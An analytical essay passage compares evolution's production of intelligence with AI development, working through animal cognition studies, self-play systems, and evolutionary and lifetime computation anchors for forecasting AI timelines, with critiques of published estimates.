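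Some animals need even less experience. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a small object that the chicks treated as a companion. When the object disappeared behind one of two screens, only one of which was large enough to hide it, the chicks went to that one. Some modern AI models still misjudge whether a book will fit on a shelf, even though they have been trained on far more images than any chick has seen.

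The five practice episodes in Artificial Analysis' test are a step towards measuring this kind of learning in machines. But the models had already had a vast amount of training, and they received a written description of the task. A wild animal gets no instructions, though it inherits a body and brain suited to the problems its ancestors faced.

Researchers also rarely test whether machines have an animal's range of abilities. With the same brain and on the same day, a crow has to find food, avoid hawks, build a nest, follow the moods of its flock and correct its mistakes in all of these. Most robot tests cover one task at a time. A robot might outperform a crow on every task in a long list and still not survive a week in a forest, partly because it cannot eat or heal.

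### Does age or rarity predict what machines can do?

The table compares the evolutionary record of several abilities with how well machines performed.

| Ability | In evolution | In machines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Very recent, one species | Better than people on some famous problems |
| Recognising familiar objects | Ancient, many lineages | Excellent |
| Walking to a goal | Ancient, many lineages | Reliable in simulation |
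| Comparing lengths and shapes | Ancient, many lineages | Often poor |
| Handling many kinds of object | More recent, few lineages | Improving quickly, still unreliable |

An ability's rarity in evolution wrongly predicts that machines will struggle to prove theorems, and its age wrongly predicts that they will struggle to recognise objects and walk. Age is the better predictor if we count only the contrast that Moravec described, between abstract problems and a child's grasp of its surroundings. But neither explains why a machine that easily recognises a bear from its silhouette has trouble deciding which of two lines is longer, since both abilities are ancient and common.

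The supply of training data explains more of the pattern. People have put vast amounts of text online, and many photographs with captions naming the objects in them, but they seldom write down how hard they grip a wet plate. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that language models can learn from this text while robots have no comparable supply of data, so engineers often have to record it themselves. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that someone steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. He had expected spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock to require touch, but robots learned to do both by sight from enough demonstrations.

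If data is the main reason, perception and movement may be hard for today's methods without being inherently hard. Playground's figures are consistent with this, since we would not expect an ability that needed half a billion years of refinement to improve so much in three months. But they do not prove it, because the tests are narrow and the remaining tasks may be much harder.

### The objection that machines learned from us

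The importance of data also weakens the case against inferring difficulty from rarity. Language models learned from text written by people, whose minds had already evolved, so they did not rediscover reasoning independently. Engineers trained them to continue human proofs, arguments and explanations, while evolution had to produce reasoning without any examples. The models' success therefore does not show that reasoning is easy to produce from scratch.

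This is a strong objection to one inference. We cannot conclude from a language model's proof that evolution was likely to produce mathematicians, or that engineers could have built such a model without people for it to learn from. The proof also does not refute Kosoy's pessimism about designing a mind from scratch or Karpathy's description of the models as ghosts of humanity.

The models do more than repeat what they have read. Nobody had written down a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, so the models could not have copied one. They relied on concepts that mathematicians had developed over centuries, as every human mathematician does. A child who grew up alone on an island would not prove the conjecture. Much of what we call human intelligence is the ability to learn from other people's work, so a machine that can do this has reproduced an important part of human intelligence.

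Access to human culture is not enough to produce that capacity. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee named Viki in their home. She learned to say only about four words, partly because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices. Other apes have learned many more words as signs or symbols, but none has learned to do algebra. Engineers therefore had to supply what apes lack, the ability to learn to reason from a record of human thought. The comparison is not entirely fair to apes, because a language model reads far more than any animal could hear in a lifetime, so apes cannot be tested with the same amount of training.

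A different reply is that engineers may use any resource they have, including everything people have written. Haber's method of fixing nitrogen still counts as a success even though it needs pressures that no microbe could produce. On this view, it doesn't matter that language models would have been much harder to build without human writing, because engineers do have that writing.

I think this reply succeeds as an answer about feasibility but not about evolution.

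Machines that learned to reason from human records show that people can build reasoning machines with what they have, but they leave open how likely reasoning was to evolve. Human records also contain no examples of abilities that no person has. Engineers can get past that limit in mathematics, because a computer can check a new proof and reward a model for finding it. Few other subjects have such a reliable way to check answers.

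### Learning without human examples

A cleaner test would be to train a system with no human text, pictures or demonstrations and see what abilities it develops. Programs that learn by playing against themselves come closest. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the board game Go and played at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Superhuman play evidently did not require human examples, although people had studied the game for more than two thousand years.

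But Go is unusually suited to this method. The program can simulate every move perfectly, and each game ends with a clear winner. People also chose the program's type of neural network, search method and goal. AlphaGo Zero could not have used what it learned to find food or talk to anyone.

In 2019 OpenAI researchers had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. The programmers had supplied these objects and made them useful, but had not shown the agents how to use them. The agents' behavior resembles tool use by cognitively complex animals, but the agents did not develop language or build on one another's inventions over generations.

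Agents that learn by trial and error have also attempted the Animal-AI tasks. A later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) tested one of them, Dreamer-v3, on all 900 tasks. The best agents from the 2019 competition did at least as well on every level as the language models of 2024, without training on human writing. But they had trained in the arena itself, and they still fell well short of children on most kinds of task.

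If a system trained in this way developed technological intelligence, that would be excellent evidence that such minds are not extremely hard to find. Failure would be much weaker evidence that they are. Suppose an experiment had an even chance of succeeding if such minds are easy to find, and almost no chance if they are hard to find. Success would practically settle the question, but failure would only halve the odds that they are easy to find.

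## The upper limits that evolution and the human body supply

Evolution produced technological intelligence with a finite amount of time, energy and computation, so those amounts were enough at least once. If we could measure them, we would have an upper limit on what the task requires, though another method might need far less.

For example, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes about a million single-digit multiplications. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Within about a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that needs only about 57,000. The school method showed only that a million steps are enough. Proving that a task needs at least a certain number of steps requires ruling out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of, and no one has done that for intelligence.

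An upper limit based on a working example has to count everything the example used, including luck. Engineers can rely on that limit only if they are at least as efficient as the example. An albatross shows that flight is possible on very little energy, but engineers who cannot build muscle and feathers need more.

### Replaying a billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They counted neurons rather than animals because a program that evolves minds has to test each candidate, which probably means simulating a brain as it develops and learns.

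The estimate starts with insects, of which there are about 10^19. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, insects have 10^24 neurons in total. The figure per insect is deliberately generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying the total by ten to cover other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, who together had fewer than 10^18 neurons.

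Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and speed in FLOPS, the number of operations per second. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS to run in real time. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than that:

*speed needed = neurons × FLOPS per neuron × speed-up = 10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOPS*

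The amount of computation needed depends heavily on how detailed the simulation must be. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that models of whole groups of neurons might need up to a thousand times less computation than the simple model. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs about 1,200 times more than the simple model, and a model that also divides each neuron into many compartments could need 10,000 times more than that.

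| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year replay | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 | 10^34 FLOPS | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOPS | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOPS | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Many compartments | 12 billion | 10^44 FLOPS | 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end appears to be a thousand times too low. Their least computationally demanding model gives 10^34 FLOPS, and applying that model's thousandfold reduction twice would produce the published 10^31.

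The correction strengthens their conclusion that the replay was far out of reach. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers became ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, computers would reach 10^34 FLOPS in about 120 years and 10^44 in nearly 190.

The required speed also depends on how long the replay lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. A ten-year replay would need a tenth of the speed of a one-year replay but the same total computation. Training runs are measured by total computation, so the comparable figures are in the right-hand column of the table, which gives each speed multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

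### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy contains the best-known estimate of this kind. Its evolution anchor is the computation needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems up to humans, and Cotra calculated it mainly from worms. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the passage. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time, and Cotra assumed that each one's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOPS. She took a middle figure of 10^21 for the typical population of our ancestors' time and multiplied:

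*10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP*

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters here. By Cotra's figures, the people alive today perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOPS, nearly as much as all the worms. She left humans out because none existed for most of the period and there were very few until recently.

The 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own multiplication comes to 10^41.

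Cotra's figure is close to the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's totals, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. With the very simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's animals perform 10^28 FLOPS in real time, a thousand times as many as Cotra's. Part of the gap comes from the number of neurons. The best-studied nematode has 302, so Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23, some 30 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. The rest comes from the computation per neuron, which is about 33 FLOPS in Cotra's worms and 1,000 in the simple model.

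### The world around the neurons

Sempere does not dispute Cotra's count of brains but objects that it leaves out their environment. Evolution already had a realistic environment, while engineers who reran it would have to simulate one. As reference points for the computation this would take, Sempere suggests the video game Minecraft, whose recommended hardware performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere on a machine capable of about 4 × 10^13 FLOPS.

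In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running this hardware for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside 10^41 FLOP. But one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed that much computation for its own surroundings, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The right figure depends on how crude a world can be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on this question and made little progress.

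In a review of Cotra's forecast, Jennifer Lin pointed out that a rerun of evolution needs simulated bodies to connect the brains to their world. It also needs a range of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution explored. Brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, and the wiring can change during an animal's life. If a program cannot represent any design capable of human-level thought, no amount of computation will make it find one.

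The blogger Meandering Moose goes further in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. During a single life, the brain's activity changes the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity. But evolution changes DNA, and a brain affects which DNA survives only as a heart or a gut does, by helping its owner reproduce. Meandering Moose therefore proposes counting atoms, and assumes one operation per atom per second, 10^28 atoms in a person, 10 billion people and a factor of a million for other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, these figures multiply to 10^60 FLOP, although the essay gives 10^70.

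Natural selection acts on whole animals, as Meandering Moose points out, but a program can determine whether a worm found food without following every atom in its gut. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably be more efficient than a close copy of nature. But nobody has shown how much detail we can safely leave out. A limit that includes every atom is almost certainly high enough, but it is too high to be useful, and any lower limit depends on guesses about what evolution did not need.

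### Starting from sunlight

Ege Erdil, another of the critics whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, avoided counting animals by starting from the energy that Earth receives. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit:

*energy per bit = Boltzmann's constant × temperature × ln 2*

Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of outer space, this would be enough to erase roughly 10^47 bits. Erdil then reduced the figure for four reasons:

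- Each FLOP probably took evolution between 100 and 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems are 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the limit.
- Only about a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy went into evolution.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, so each erasure takes 100 times as much energy.

Together these reduce the figure by a factor of 10^10 to 10^13. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The amount of sunlight is well established, but most of the reductions are rough guesses.

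Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human body. They assumed that an average joule of sunlight produces no more computation than an average joule of the food people eat, and got about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

The published figure of 2 × 10^40 FLOP does not follow from the conversion given for it. A person uses about 100 watts, so if the brain performs 10^15 FLOPS, the body gets about 10^13 operations from each joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, which would produce 4 × 10^46 FLOP. The published figure is about two million times lower, so it must include an error or further large reductions, perhaps for sunlight that no living thing used. Until someone explains the difference, it is not a reliable ceiling.

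Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge another weakness in any limit based on energy. Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, as when a computer models a falling drop of water. The amount of computation that Earth's energy could have supported is therefore not an upper limit on the computation needed to simulate what happened on Earth.

### Several planets' worth of luck

All these totals are for one planet, which may have been lucky, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Erdil used a scenario from Hanson's work on civilisations that expand through space, in which such a civilisation begins on only about one planet in 10^20. If engineers had to simulate 10^20 planets, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would become 10^61.

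Erdil thought the true correction would be much smaller because, as the AI researcher John Schulman pointed out, running one search for longer is usually far more effective than running many short ones and picking the best. In the hard-steps model, for example, if six hard steps have to happen in order, the chance of success grows roughly with the sixth power of the time available, so a search that runs about 2,200 times longer is 10^20 times as likely to succeed. Erdil concluded that luck adds at most six orders of magnitude, which raises the anchor to 10^47.

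He also argued that it might add nothing, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, while the last hard step should have come about 300 million years ago. This is a weak reason to ignore luck, since the last hard step can be very recent. If Hard Intelligence were true, with odds of one in 10^1000, even a single long search with six hard steps would have to run about 10^167 times longer.

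### Savings from directed search

Other corrections lower the total. Much of evolution's work had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have killed their carriers every time, and it makes no use of similarities between mutations' effects, whereas an engineer can record failures and avoid repeating them.

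Engineers can also test a candidate without much computation. A program might measure a simulated animal's competence in a few minutes of simulated time instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom point out that AI programs often develop in very abstract settings, such as simple games or the symbols of mathematics, which take little computation to simulate.

They could not say how much all this would reduce the computation needed, but suggested that it might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reductions of those sizes would lower Cotra's anchor to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. In 2011 the K computer could have performed 10^16 FLOP in one second, while 10^36 FLOP is far beyond any computer. Cotra was more cautious and assumed, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, that better methods could eventually reduce the requirement by at most five orders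 of magnitude.

Correcting for environments and luck could raise the anchor by more than ten orders of magnitude, and directed search could lower it by even more. Its exact value therefore matters much less than whether engineers are anywhere near it.

### How far training runs have come

Training runs are still very far below this limit. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) describes a newer estimate from a New York Times graphic, based on Epoch AI's estimates, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10^27 operations to train. That is about twice the Grok 4 figure and more than 50 million times as many operations as GPT-1 took in 2018.

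Strong models do not always need that much compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. A reader added that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the most powerful ones may have used more.

Cotra estimates that the nervous systems alive in our ancestors' time together performed 10^25 FLOP every second. Training GPT-6 Astra took 10^27 FLOP, as much as those nervous systems performed in 100 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar comparison with GPT-4 and found it hard to take the anchor seriously when so much progress had come from so little computation. The comparison suggests that evolution used its computation very inefficiently, at least as a way to produce intelligence. But it makes the engineers look more efficient than they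 were, because GPT-6 Astra learned from human writing, and its total excludes the computation that produced the writers.

Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP is about 10^14 times the computation used for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a training run would reach the anchor in about 20 years. That growth could not continue so long with chips like today's, which perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 operations would take as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 25,000 years.

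### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

Cotra used the evolution anchor as one of six estimates of the computation that transformative AI would need, and gave it a weight of 10 percent. In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander examined why her central date of about 2052 had been too late.

Cotra's error was mostly that she underestimated how fast engineers would approach the anchors. She and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year. Effective computation is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently researchers' methods use it. According to data from Epoch AI, the true rate was 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. That gap would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

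Cotra predicted spending and the price of computing fairly accurately, but she expected better methods to improve efficiency by about 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Her main source was a study of programs that classify images, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than that. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones.

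Alexander also found that the choice of biological anchors made little difference. When he kept only the most plausible one, a system that computes like a human brain and can plan over hours or days, the date barely changed because the highest and lowest anchors had roughly cancelled out. The forecast's failure and successes are therefore hardly evidence against or for the evolution anchor. They show that a limit on total computation is a poor guide to dates unless forecasters also know how quickly people's methods will improve.

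### The power and computation of one brain

A single human being gives much lower upper limits than evolution does, but each covers only part of the task. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking needs no more power than a dim light bulb, at least in a brain. Over the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds, the brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly half the electricity an average American home uses in a year. Assuming 10^12 operations per joule, training GPT-6 Astra took at least 50,000 times as much energy, though its developers can copy the trained model as often as they like.

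This limit applies to matter arranged the way evolution arranged it, and nobody knows how to build a brain out of neurons. It also leaves out the rest of the body, which keeps the brain alive and uses about four times as much power.

The brain runs on 20 watts, which limits how much computation it can perform. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more than 7 × 10^21 FLOPS. That is also the highest estimate that Joe Carlsmith considered in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the lowest was 10^12, more than nine orders of magnitude less.

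Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both estimates assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

If Carlsmith's central figure is right, a single AI chip is now fast enough to run a human-level mind, since it performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. It would not have enough memory, though. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses takes one byte, the total is 100 terabytes, hundreds of times what such a chip can hold. But companies already run many thousands of chips together, so neither speed nor memory is a serious obstacle. Carlsmith's estimate does not include the work of finding the software, which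 evolution did over hundreds of millions of years.

### The computation of one lifetime

A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOPS performs 10^24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from this kind of calculation, then adjusts upward to about 10^27 FLOP because machines have usually been less efficient than their biological counterparts.

Training runs have already passed the smaller figure. Google's language model PaLM used about 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and GPT-6 Astra used about a thousand times as much, which is roughly Cotra's lifetime anchor. But if the brain needs 10^21 FLOPS, a lifetime of brain computation takes 10^30 FLOP, and no training run is close to that.

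*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes the lifetime anchor as the lower end of Cotra's range and the evolution anchor as the upper end. The lifetime anchor is a reasonable low estimate if we doubt that engineers will soon train machines as efficiently as a brain learns, but it is not a true lower limit, because a better design than the brain might need less computation to learn the same things.

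The lifetime figure is an upper limit only for a learner that starts with as much as a newborn baby has. Meandering Moose notes that treating a baby's brain like an untrained network assumes that very little intelligence is built in at birth. If evolution built in a great deal, engineers have to supply it some other way, and the lifetime figure doesn't include what that takes. The evolution anchor does, which is the main reason it is so much larger.

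### The size of the genome

The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have built into the brain. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four possible letters, so it carries two bits of information. The total is about 775 megabytes, and only part of that involves the brain.

The genome is therefore far too small to list the brain's 100 trillion connections, as Patel pointed out to Karpathy. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). In a brain with 100 billion neurons, identifying the neuron at the end of a connection takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is a little over 100 billion. Listing all 100 trillion connections would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes instead have to contain rules for growing the connections, such as which types of neuron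 should connect to which.

Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate rather than learned from scratch, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. A short set of rules can produce a lot of structure, and the bottleneck may even help by forcing evolution toward rules that work in many situations.

The genome's size, 775 megabytes, is encouraging for engineers because it limits how long a description of the starting design has to be. They don't need to write out billions of separate mental tricks by hand. Companies already distribute programs and models far larger than the genome. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, but most of that corresponds to what a person learns in life rather than to the genome. The genome's closer counterpart is the code that defines and trains the network, which is much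 shorter than the trained model.

However, a short description can be hard to find, as with the ten-letter password. About 10^(1.9 billion) possible sequences are as long as the genome, and we cannot tell from the genome's size how many of them would produce an intelligent animal.

The figure also leaves out the biological machinery that reads the genome. A DNA sequence produces a brain only inside a living cell that can already copy genes and make proteins, and the embryo then needs a womb. Much of development also follows from the laws of physics and chemistry, since proteins fold and cells stick together without the genome having to describe how. An engineer who uses different materials can't rely on any of this and might need a longer description.

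Cotra based another of her anchors on the genome. She imagined a neural network that performs as much computation per second as the brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. She estimated that training it would take about 10^33 FLOP, a million times more than training GPT-6 Astra. The estimate assumes a very unusual network, since today's models have far more parameters relative to the computation they perform.

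### A billion seconds of experience

A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and been awake for about two thirds of them. That is enough experience to learn a language, a trade or a science. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words by age 30. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 30,000 times as much text. So a learner can in principle manage with far less language than today's models receive.

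People also learn from what they see, which makes the comparison less one-sided. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 30 years of waking life, that adds up to about 800 terabytes from one eye, more than ten times as much raw data as Llama 3's text. But people who are blind from birth reason as well as anyone else, so most of that data cannot be essential. The raw quantity is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn from sight, because one second of it is usually almost identical to the next.

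The limit on experience, like the limit on computation, assumes a brain that evolution has already prepared. It also assumes that someone teaches the learner. A child learns a language that other people developed, and a physics student learns in a year what took physicists centuries to discover. A billion seconds is therefore an upper limit only on the experience needed to acquire existing knowledge.

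By a rough calculation, the second task might add as much as 10^35 FLOP, the total for all human thinking so far. Demographers estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion people have ever been born. The total assumes that each brain performed 10^15 FLOPS and that each person lived for a billion seconds, which is generous because so many died as children. This thinking took humans from a few stone tools to modern science, though most of it went on other things, such as finding food and raising children. The total is 100 billion times the computation of a single life but only a millionth of Cotra's evolution anchor.
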